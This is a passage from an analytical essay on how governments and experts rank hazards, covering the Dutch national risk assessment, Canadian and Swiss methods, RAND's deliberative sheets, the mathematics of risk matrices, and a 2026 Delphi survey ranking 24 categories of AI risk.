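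Changing the weights has a smaller effect on the top of the ranking. Under the standard conversion, scenario IV stays first in all five weight profiles. Scenarios II and V swap places in the two profiles that give the environment the least weight, because V would be catastrophic for nature and II would not affect it.

Real scenarios could have closer scores than these and swap places more often. Still, the example suggests that a government can trust the order at the top of such a list more than in the middle. It also supports sorting scenarios into broad groups, as the 2008 guide does, rather than debating their exact ranks.

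The five profiles are a weaker test than they appear, because the weight on deaths varies only from 10% to 14%. They cannot show what would happen if deaths counted for half of the total. The designers admitted in 2008 that they had chosen the profiles by intuition. According to the Dutch government's later manual, the justice ministry's research centre (WODC) could not confirm that the profiles represent the range of values in Dutch society. The government kept them on the grounds that they can still draw attention to scenarios that matter more to some people than to others.

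By 2012 the standard checks no longer included medals or pairs. Analysts recalculated the totals with the experts' highest and lowest estimates, the four profiles, equal weights for the five interests, and letter values that were either evenly spaced or rose tenfold at each step. According to the manual, evenly spaced values move scenarios that score fairly high on many criteria up the ranking, while tenfold values move catastrophes up. Analysts who run both can therefore see whether a scenario's rank comes from many fairly high scores or from one extreme harm.

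### Vlek's criticism and the 2022 assessment

Charles Vlek reviewed the Dutch method in 2013 and questioned how scientifically solid its results were. The weaknesses he listed include a "rigid multicriteria impact evaluation", forced comparison of very different scenarios, mixed methods for estimating likelihood, and unclear rules for deciding which risks are acceptable. He also thought that an assessment run by experts could pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians.

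The criticism that the method is rigid is partly fair, since analysts score every scenario, from a flood to a criminal takeover of public administration, on the same ten criteria with the same standard weights. But a comparison needs some fixed rules, because analysts who chose different weights for each scenario could produce almost any order they liked. The sensitivity checks reasonably address doubts about the weights and the letter values, but they don't address missing or overlapping criteria. A long power cut, for example, can score under basic necessities, cost and daily life for what is partly the same harm.

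Other objections concern the people who give the scores. According to Nas, Vlek argued that experts may protect their own interests or those of their employers, that dominant members can sway a meeting, and that outsiders cannot easily reproduce the judgements. The method's designers addressed the criticism the same year in Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink (2013), *What can we learn from the evaluation of the dutch national risk assessment?*. Nas cites their article for the Dutch safeguard against biased experts, which is to bring together a large and varied group. Vlek doubted that experts could validate one another's judgements and wanted outside reviewers. His position is the stronger one where the experts share a profession or a source of funding, because a varied group reduces bias only if its members make different errors.

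The Dutch have revised the method several times since, but Nas found that its central principles stayed the same up to 2019. In the 2022 assessment, experts still scored written scenarios on five-point scales for impact and likelihood. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts has added the international legal order to its list of interests, which now has six entries, and covers more than 60 scenarios in nine themes.

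The analysts keep likelihood and impact separate and let readers order the results by likelihood, by impact or by both together. A flood from the sea and a pandemic similar to Covid-19 have the greatest impact. The pandemic is also among the nine scenarios that rank highest on both measures together, but the flood is not. Wildfire is among the nine and has one of the highest likelihoods. The analysts say policymakers should choose between these orders. That partly addresses Vlek's concern about experts pre-empting politicians, although the experts' choices of criteria and weights still affect every order the politicians see.

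### Canada and Switzerland

Canada also has groups score written scenarios, but it relies less on calculation. According to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants from governments, Indigenous organisations, universities, charities and business discuss each scenario and then vote on its severity for people, the economy, the environment, government and social function. They vote by order of magnitude, from "limited" to "catastrophic". Specialists in each hazard estimate the likelihood from historical data and refine their estimates in discussion.

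The department describes no formula for combining the five categories. It does use a common measure earlier in the process, the average annualised loss (the expected cost of a hazard per year), to decide how large an event each scenario should describe. Because this measure is in money, it is most informative about hazards that destroy property, and the votes have to cover what it leaves out.

Switzerland goes furthest in combining scores into a single number. Its Federal Office for Civil Protection puts a price on each kind of damage and adds the results in francs. Swiss officials therefore have to state openly what a death or a ruined hectare is worth, while Canadian participants can leave this to their own judgement when they vote. Critics can dispute a Swiss price and recalculate the ranking. It is harder to check a Canadian vote like this, but voters can take account of harms for which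 nobody would accept a price.

### Ranking without a formula

In a deliberative ranking, a panel puts hazards in order by judgement. All members read the same summary sheets, which describe each hazard by a fixed set of attributes. They typically rank the hazards alone, discuss their reasons and then rank them again. Members do not have to agree on weights, and they can consider interactions between harms that a weighted sum would miss, such as an epidemic that is much worse because it also disables the hospitals.

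Such a panel depends heavily on what its summary sheets contain. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) describes how the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, prepared such sheets for the Department of Homeland Security. The project had four steps: selecting hazards, selecting attributes, collecting data and describing each hazard. None of these steps combines the attributes into a total. The sheets were meant to inform the department's discussion of priorities.

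The researchers and a committee of officials settled on 28 threats and hazards, from earthquakes and nuclear attack to counterfeit goods and human trafficking. They described the consequences of each with seven attributes:

- deaths
- injuries and illnesses
- loss of public confidence in safety and security
- economic damage
- disruption of infrastructure
- environmental damage
- disruption of essential government functions

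Further attributes cover how often the hazard occurs, how predictable it is and how precise the estimates are.

For deaths, injuries and economic damage, the sheets give both the yearly average and the worst single episode. Drug trafficking and a nuclear attack would look very different on these two measures, since drug trafficking kills people every year, while a nuclear attack may never happen but could kill a great many at once. Anyone using a formula has to decide in advance how much each measure counts. A panel can instead discuss how to weigh them, although two panels may reach different conclusions from the same sheet.

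Willis and colleagues also tried to make the set of attributes complete, short and free of overlap, so that readers would not count the same harm twice. The Dutch designers faced the same problem with their ten criteria. Double counting can still happen without the formula, because a panel member who sees one loss described under three headings may well give it three times the attention.

A panel also needs a rule for combining its members' rankings. Majority voting can produce a cycle, which a weighted sum cannot. Suppose one member orders the three hazards A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three members place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so majority voting gives no order. Averaging the ranks would leave all three hazards tied.

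It therefore matters how closely the members agree before and after their discussion. If their separate rankings were already similar, the rule for combining them would make little difference. If they only converge after talking, the cause could be better information or deference to a confident colleague, and the final ranking alone does not show which. Having several panels rank the hazards from the same sheets would help, because separate groups are unlikely to defer to the same person. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise with RAND's 2018 material, because the completed sheets are in a restricted volume. The department also kept the findings on priorities for its own report.

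## How far can the resulting order be trusted?

Even accurate scores can put two hazards in the wrong order, whatever rule produced them, because every score stands for a band of values. Suppose an impact band runs from 10 to 100 units of harm, and place two invented hazards on the UK's likelihood scale:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Likelihood score | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
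| X | 4.9% | 3 | 99 units | 4.85 units |
| Y | 5.1% | 4 | 11 units | 0.56 units |

Both have the same impact score and Y has the higher likelihood score, so anyone reading the grid would rank Y above X, even though X has more than eight times the expected harm. This happens even when every score is correct. X's harm is nine times Y's, but both fall in the same impact band. Y's likelihood is only 0.2 percentage points higher, which is far less than anyone can estimate for a rare emergency, but the 5% boundary falls between the two likelihoods.

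Moving the boundary would fix the problem for this pair but cause it for another. If each impact band spans a tenfold range, a hazard that is one likelihood band above another but in the same impact band may have little more than a tenth of the other's expected harm. A hazard that is one impact band higher but in the same likelihood band may have little more than a fifth. The order is reliable when one hazard is at least one band higher on both scales, because its lowest possible expected harm is then no smaller than the other's highest.

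If the UK's impact score measured a single quantity in tenfold bands, the 2026 matrix would show that the pandemic and the water failure have more expected harm than a flood or a heatwave, which are one band lower on both likelihood and impact. It would not show that they have more expected harm than severe space weather, which has the same likelihood score and an impact score one lower.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

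Many organisations also colour the cells of a matrix, typically green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined whether such ratings can agree with expected harm. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that they can do so only roughly. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his three conditions:

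- Weak consistency: every point in a red cell has a higher expected harm than every point in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a hazard whose likelihood and impact both rise cannot go from green to red without passing through a cell of another colour.
- Consistent colouring: hazards with equal expected harm have the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox applies it only to the extremes. A cell is red if its hazards can be as serious as those in other red cells and none is as minor as a hazard in a green cell. The rule for green is the reverse, and the remaining cells get an intermediate colour.

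Weak consistency alone prevents a red cell from sharing an edge with a green one. If hazard X's cell were green and hazard Y's red, for example, the green hazard would have eight times the expected harm of the red one. The same problem arises at any shared edge. Impact has to fall as likelihood rises to keep expected harm constant, so a line of equal expected harm slopes down across the edge. Some points on the green side lie above the line and therefore have more expected harm than points on the red side that lie below it. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

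Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the lowest band of either scale, if that band goes down to zero. A catastrophe can be so unlikely that its expected harm is smaller than that of a minor hazard in the green corner. By adding the other two conditions, Cox proved that every cell in the lowest row and column must be green and that no cell in the next row or column can be red. This leaves only one possible colouring for a three-colour matrix with three or four bands on each scale. The four-by-four version has seven green cells along the bottom and left edges, four red cells in the top right corner and five yellow cells between them.

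JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports on a review that found inconsistently coloured risk matrices in most of the papers examined, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

Many officials would also dislike the consistent colouring. On a five-by-five grid, a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band would have to be green, like a trivial accident in the same band. A government that cares more about catastrophes than their expected harm would suggest could reasonably refuse, but it would then be ranking by something other than expected harm, and should say what. Vlek made a related complaint that the Dutch assessment used probability times effect half-heartedly.

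### When a matrix does worse than a coin

Cox's best-known result concerns hazards whose likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that the more harmful ones are less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the relationship he used:

frequency = z − severity, where z is a constant.

In this example, z = 0.75 and both scales run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high. Hazards low on both scales get a low rating, and those high on only one get a medium rating.

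| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

Every hazard on this line rated low has an expected harm of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has less. So whenever two ratings differ, the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher. A coin toss would be right half the time, which is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

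A negative correlation does not always have this effect. If z is 1.25 instead, the middle of the line passes through the high-high cell, and the matrix correctly orders every pair of hazards with different ratings. The result depends on where the hazards lie relative to the boundaries, and the assessors may not know this when they draw the grid.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations in many, if not most, of the places where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards rarer. Compilers probably strengthen the pattern because they tend to leave out hazards that are both unlikely and mild, so a mild hazard usually has to be fairly likely to get into a register.

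To test Cox's concern on real hazards, the three researchers placed 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood on a matrix. They used Canadian prevalence figures from 1987 to 1996 and severity categories adapted from the UK's National Health Service. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, strong enough for Cox's problem to arise. Even so, the matrix correctly separated the infections into the two ratings they occupied, low and medium. Epstein–Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while no infection rated low exceeded 3. But risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

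The researchers found a reversal only after they had fitted a curve to the 12 infections and generated four more hazards from it. Two of these got a medium rating, although their calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were both lower than that of an infection rated low. This is fairly weak evidence about how often reversals happen in practice, because the real data contained none and the severity values were judgements rounded to powers of ten.

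### Ties and the lowest band

A risk matrix does not rank hazards that share a cell. In the 2026 UK matrix, the cell for impact 4 and likelihood 4 alone leaves at least 21 pairs of hazards unranked.

Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Matrices with logarithmic bands can do better. With the UK's likelihood bands, tenfold impact bands and hazards spread evenly over the 25 cells, the cells alone are enough to rank about half of all pairs. The share would be lower on a real register if its hazards cluster in a few cells.

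The UK's lowest likelihood band hides especially large differences in likelihood because it has no lower limit. Its upper limit is 0.2%. A scenario with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year has about a 0.005% chance over five years, so the band spans a fortyfold range even if assessors consider nothing rarer. Each of the next three bands spans a fivefold range. The government assesses attacks over two years, so an attack with the same annual chance has a 0.002% chance over that period, and the band spans a hundredfold range.

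This matters most for catastrophes. Suppose two scenarios would each kill 100,000 people, one with a 0.2% chance over five years and the other with a 0.005% chance. Expected deaths are about 200 for the first and 5 for the second, but the two would sit side by side in the matrix. The top impact band also has no upper limit, so expected deaths for two hazards in that corner could differ even more.

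The government could add boundaries at 0.04% and 0.008%, which would continue the fivefold pattern almost to the 1 in 100,000 level. The extra columns would help only if assessors can tell such small chances apart. Geological records may make this possible for a volcanic eruption. But an assessor may have no good reason to choose 0.03% over 0.01% for a kind of attack that has never happened, so a finer scale would add false precision there.

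### Matrices as displays and screening tools

People who defend risk matrices mostly accept Cox's mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values matrices for keeping a workshop on track, presenting complex data concisely and directing attention to the highest risks. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating it produces. He concedes that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

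The matrix is useful as a display. An official who sees that two departments have placed similar hazards far apart can ask why, and the answer may improve both assessments. Reversals in the ranking do little harm if nobody treats a one-band difference as conclusive.

Screening is a harder case because a small difference in score can decide whether a hazard is kept or dropped. If a government planned only for hazards with a likelihood score of at least 4, it would keep Y and drop X. A sensible screen would therefore use a low cut-off, and analysts would review the hazards just below it. They can then use the matrix to remove clearly minor hazards and spend their time on the rest.

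In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who had used matrices in a crewed spaceflight programme, argued that risk is not simply probability times impact, because both are uncertain quantities with distributions and can't be multiplied like single numbers. His programme defined each of the five levels in specific engineering terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion. This should make scores more consistent within a class, but it is harder to do on a national register, where the same scale has to cover a flood and a cyber attack. The blog's author agreed that the effort was worthwhile for spaceflight but thought Cox's rules still applied to quicker assessments.

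A lack of data is a reason to use a simple method such as a risk matrix, but it also makes the placement of hazards less reliable, so it doesn't justify trusting the order. Another common defence of matrices is that there is often nothing better. Even *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which is critical of them, notes that people recommend them when they have little or no data.

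Vatanpour and colleagues would keep risk matrices but use the results to inform decisions, not determine them. They want users to consider whether likelihood and severity are likely to be negatively correlated. They also describe a fix used in drinking-water planning in Alberta, Canada, where assessors assign numerical values to frequency and consequence and multiply the two to place each risk on the matrix. This probably avoids ratings that are worse than random, if the values are reasonable.

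### How people score and read matrices

Two careful assessors can score the same hazard differently because its consequences are uncertain. Suppose an accident has a 90% chance of causing 5 units of harm and a 10% chance of causing 500. The most likely harm is 5, the average is 54.5 and the worst case is 500. On a scale with tenfold bands, each of these figures falls in a different band. The UK's reasonable worst-case rule only partly solves this, because assessors may disagree about whether a 10% chance is too unlikely to include.

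The international standard on risk assessment, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, warns of significant variation between people who rate risks with a matrix. Severity scores for software flaws have a similar problem. The study *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* notes that these scores depend on the assessor's experience, interpretation and diligence, and that earlier research found disagreement even among experts.

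The format can also change the scores. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) asked healthcare professionals to assess identical scenarios both on an ordinary matrix and by marking a range of likelihood and a range of impact, which together form a rectangle on the grid. The results differed systematically, especially for probability, and also varied between occupations and with experience of infrastructure. The researchers suggest that showing uncertainty may make assessments more transparent and nuanced. That is plausible, but a difference between the two formats does not show which is more accurate.

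The evidence on how people read a finished matrix is better. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with samples chosen to match the UK population by age and sex. Both used fictional flood risks and the UK register's likelihood bands, and the researchers told participants that each step on the scale meant a fivefold increase.

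In the first experiment, 1,426 participants each saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text. They read off positions well, with average scores of 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8, but found comparing risks much harder. On 18 questions that required understanding the unequal steps, such as which of two risks had fallen more, average scores were 7.2 to 7.8. Participants who saw the matrix with growing cells scored slightly higher than those who saw the text, and scores for the other two matrices did not differ significantly from those for the text.

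In the second experiment, with 1,273 participants, some saw bands numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. They averaged 10.39 out of 18 on the comparison questions, compared with 7.61 for those who saw the standard numbers. The new labels make it easy to judge how many times larger one risk is than another, which could explain part of the gain, but the researchers still found a clear improvement after removing the questions that asked this. The new labels also raised scores from 7.9 to 9.9 among the 369 people with some experience of matrices, so familiarity alone does not solve the problem.

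The Cabinet Office's 2023 matrix has cells that grow towards the top right but keeps the numbers 1 to 5, so it uses the design change with the smaller and less certain benefit. The experiments have limits, since participants saw only one or two risks at a time and most were not professionals. But even with the better labels, participants got more than 40% of the comparison questions wrong.

Colour may introduce a further bias. The Winton Centre, a research group at Cambridge, reports in a leaflet on its studies of matrix design that people favoured actions that moved a risk into a cell of another colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. If red begins at a 5% likelihood, cutting a risk from 5.1% to 4.9% could look better than cutting another from 24% to 6%, although the second cut is 90 times as large in percentage points. The group advises against using colour when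 the aim is to inform.

### Which differences in rank are real?

*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) calls uncertainty a central part of risk management that is often handled inadequately. The UK records it with both confidence ratings and uncertainty lines. A low confidence rating means the evidence is poor, but readers can't use it to calculate how far the hazard might move. They can use an uncertainty line for this if they know how often such lines should contain the true value. The Cabinet Office's published method does not state whether that is nine times out of ten or only most of the time.

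In the 2026 register, the lines showing the range for the digital outage are very long. If impact rises tenfold with each band, the expected harm at the top of the range could be more than 2,500 times that at the bottom. The outage's plotted position is therefore weak evidence of whether it belongs above or below its neighbours.

Ranges for several hazards can be turned into rank intervals, which give the highest and lowest rank that each could plausibly have. An analyst can find them with a Monte Carlo simulation like the Dutch one, ranking the hazards thousands of times with values drawn at random from their ranges. The middle 90% of a hazard's ranks would be one reasonable interval. Here is an invented example with three hazards:

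| Hazard | Range of expected deaths | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 40–400 | 1–2 |
| Storm | 20–200 | 1–2 |
| Chemical leak | 1–10 | 3 |

Ranking by central estimates puts the flood first, the storm second and the leak third. If each hazard's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within its range on a logarithmic scale, the flood ranks above the storm in about 76% of random draws, and the leak is last in all of them. A government can therefore rely on the leak's position but should treat the flood's lead over the storm as moderately probable.

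This calculation assumes that errors in the estimates are independent. If most of the uncertainty about both the flood and the storm comes from one climate model, an error in that model would raise or lower both estimates together. The flood could then rank above the storm in every draw, even though their ranges overlap. Analysts should therefore use the same value for a shared assumption across all the hazards it affects in each draw.

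Assessors may also give different ranges for the same hazard. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* (Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, 2025) studies ways of pooling such judgements on a critical infrastructure project and compares them with fixed scores. It notes that nobody had yet tested or validated this combination of graphical ranges and pooling. Whichever method an analyst uses, overconfident assessors' narrow ranges will make the rank intervals too narrow and the order look more certain than it is.

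Another weakness is that one scenario in one cell describes only part of a hazard. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, show how this can put weather warnings in the wrong order. Suppose a service issues a warning only if a single severity level has a probability of at least 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. Only the second triggers a warning, although the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate weather.

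They solve this by using overlapping categories (moderate or worse, severe or worse, extreme) and having forecasters judge the probability of each. The warning is the highest level that any of these probabilities justifies, so it can't fall when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe. National assessors could do something similar by estimating the chance of at least 100 deaths, at least 1,000 and at least 10,000 from each hazard. This would take more work than assessing one scenario, but the rank would depend less on which version of the hazard a department chose to describe.

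Taggart and Wilke also devised a method for scoring forecasters that rewards accurate probabilities and can be used to compare warning systems. Weather services can use it because they issue many forecasts and soon learn what happened. Assessors of national emergencies get far less feedback, but they can check groups of entries. If 20 independent scenarios each have a 5–25% chance of happening over five years, between one and five should happen on average. Ten would be strong evidence that the assessors had set the likelihoods too low. This tests the band as a whole, but not the order of the entries within it.

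## How have experts ranked AI risks against one another?

Ranking AI risks relies far more on expert opinion than ranking floods does, because most AI risks have no comparable record of how often they have occurred. Earlier surveys mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk separately.

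The 24 risks are the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. These categories are much broader than the scenarios in a national register. One category, weapons and cyberattacks, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a single person who misuses an off-the-shelf AI tool. UK assessors score a written scenario, but each member of this panel had to imagine what the risk would look like, so experts who disagreed may have been thinking of different events.

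### Three rounds and two scenarios

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, members saw charts of the previous round's ratings and read other members' comments, and could then revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others, but it doesn't stop members from moving their ratings towards the majority view shown in the charts.

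Experts qualified if they had two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine members said they worked for a frontier AI company. The researchers could calculate response rates for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 invited people took part. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer may worry about AI more than other experts do. This would inflate all the probabilities, but it would change the order only if the volunteers' extra worry were greater for some risks than for others.

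The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### From 100 points to two numbers

For each risk and scenario, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The rubric describes the levels in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The table shows two of these areas.

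| Level | Score | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | 2 | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 3 | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | 4 | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | 5 | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

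MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page from the research group behind the study, works through an example. An expert gives 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic. The mean severity is:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

The probability of catastrophe is simply the last share, 5%. The researchers then average each number over all the experts who rated the risk.

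Mean severity, like the averages of logarithmic scores in national assessments, can be the same for risks with very different expected costs. Most levels on the money scale span a hundredfold range. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance each of negligible and catastrophic harm. The first would cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, 500 times as much.

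The probability of catastrophe avoids this problem but doesn't count any harm below the top level. A risk certain to kill 900,000 people and do no other harm would have a catastrophe probability of zero.

Averaging across experts also hides disagreement. If 20 experts out of 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the other 80 put it at 4%, the mean is 21.2%, a figure none of them gave. The caption to the team's interactive chart, MIT's *Delphi findings*, wrongly describes the mean as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", when each expert spread points over all five levels. Saeri and colleagues report that the typical expert's expected harm was around "substantial", while views diverged sharply on the chance of catastrophe, the figure that news reports quote most.

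### The top five

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI with abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking that could cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states that race one another and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
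| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to make or use weapons, including malware | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | Control and wealth concentrated in those who own powerful AI | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | AI that unintentionally produces or spreads falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The five risks have nearly the same mean severity. Three are equal to two decimal places, and the first and fifth differ by only 0.05. If the average expert moved 5 of the 100 points up by one level, false information would tie for first. It makes more sense to treat the five as an unranked group, and a sixth risk with a mean just below 3.44 would belong in it almost as much. The paper itself is inconsistent about the top risks, since its executive summary names four highest-severity risks and omits competitive dynamics, which ties for first.

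The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, but they give a different ranking. The top three are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. Three risks follow at about 17%: competitive dynamics, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with those of people), and environmental harm, for which the figure comes from PPC Land, a trade news site. Governance failure is seventh at about 14%, so false information falls from fifth place to eighth at best.

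The two lists are easy to confuse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that five main risks "stood out with higher probabilities", but the paper's top five are the risks with the highest mean severity. At least three risks outside the top five have a higher probability of catastrophe than false information, which is in it. By default, the team's chart sorts the risks by probability of catastrophe, so its order differs from that of the paper's table.

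The intervals show how much of the order by probability could be due to chance. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means taking many random resamples of the experts' answers and working out the mean each time. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the chance that dangerous capabilities would still come out ahead in a much larger panel of similar experts is about:

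- 55% against weapons and cyberattacks
- 81% against power centralisation
- 92% against competitive dynamics
- over 99% against false information.

So the top two risks could almost as easily have ranked in the opposite order. The gap between the first risk and the fifth probably reflects a real difference in what such experts believe, though bootstrapping can't test whether those beliefs are correct.

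### How mitigation changes the order

Under pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell, by between 0.36 and 0.53. Probabilities of catastrophe fell by very different amounts:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Approximate proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
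| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 30% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

With safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Environmental harm therefore moves into the top group, and competitive dynamics drops well down the list.

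Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher. The last reason probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm started from almost the same figure, yet one fell by about twice the proportion of the other. One panellist argued that developers could reduce competitive pressure fairly easily, for example by setting up a mutual insurer to police one another. By contrast, another expected data centres and large models to keep consuming energy and straining resources.

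A government with money to spend might care more about the size of the fall than about either ranking, because that is what its money would buy. The study can't settle the question, because the researchers did not ask what any safeguard would cost or which ones would work. They also kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring the experts on a budget, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies. One expert objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers do not economise on safety.

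### Severity and concern

In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them as causes of harm over the same five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of the panel), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Disinformation means deliberate campaigns, unlike the accidental falsehoods in the severity list. Loss of consensus reality means people no longer share a common set of facts.

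An expert who picked three risks at random would choose any given one 12.5% of the time, so even the most frequently chosen risk was picked only about twice as often as it would be by chance. Competitive dynamics and false information are missing from this top five. The severity and concern rankings differ most for overreliance, the risk that people trust or depend on AI too much, which ranks 20th by severity and 8th by concern.

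Some of the difference probably comes from the question, which asked about concern without mentioning catastrophe. One panellist chose overreliance because it could gradually erode human judgement in health care, education and government and would be very hard to reverse. They passed over more probable risks, such as privacy breaches, that safeguards would probably reduce soon. Those are sensible reasons to prioritise a risk, but neither mean severity nor the probability of catastrophe measures how reversible or neglected it is.

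The two rankings also come from different groups of people. Everyone could name overreliance as a concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out for other reasons, such as familiarity. This could be tested by recalculating the concern ranking for each risk using only the people who rated its severity. If overreliance still ranked far higher on concern, the difference would have to come from the question asked.

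### Different experts for different risks

The number of experts who rated each risk ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If one expert raised a probability from 10% to 60%, the mean would rise by about 1.5 percentage points with 34 raters and 0.3 with 163. Environmental harm, misalignment and competitive dynamics have means within about a percentage point of one another, so one expert's answer could change their order.

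A larger problem is that the 24 scores have no common group of raters. If specialists in weapons are more pessimistic than specialists in misinformation, weapons will rank higher even if the two groups would agree after discussing the risks. The UK has review groups that compare scores across departments, but the Delphi panel had no equivalent for severity.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, though they accept that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. Specialist knowledge is a good reason to ask experts how bad a single risk could be, but a less convincing reason to rank one group's answers against another's. An analyst could partly fix this problem with the existing public data. Experts claimed expertise in more than eight risks on average, so for many pairs of risks the analyst could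 use only the people who rated both. A weapons specialist's general pessimism would then affect both scores and largely cancel out.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

The scale for financial losses has a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin at $100 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore has no level. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six experts because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They decided against adding a sixth level to keep the survey manageable. One panellist asked where to put a loss that fell in the gap. Anyone who expected such a loss had to assign it to the level above or below, and that choice directly affects the estimated probability of catastrophe.

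Experts also differed over whether a catastrophe had to be a single event. Axios describes it as one, but the question asked about harm over five years, and some panellists treated the $100 billion threshold as $20 billion a year. By that standard, one wrote, AI-enabled financial scams are already catastrophic. Another called the question about employment "severely flawed" because the loss would reach $100 billion if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, even if AI had made society better off overall. An expert who reasons like this can give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting what most readers would call a disaster.

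A third panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The panellist's example was a statistical model that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants and may die. The model looks very harmful on its own, but less so if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance wouldn't cover.

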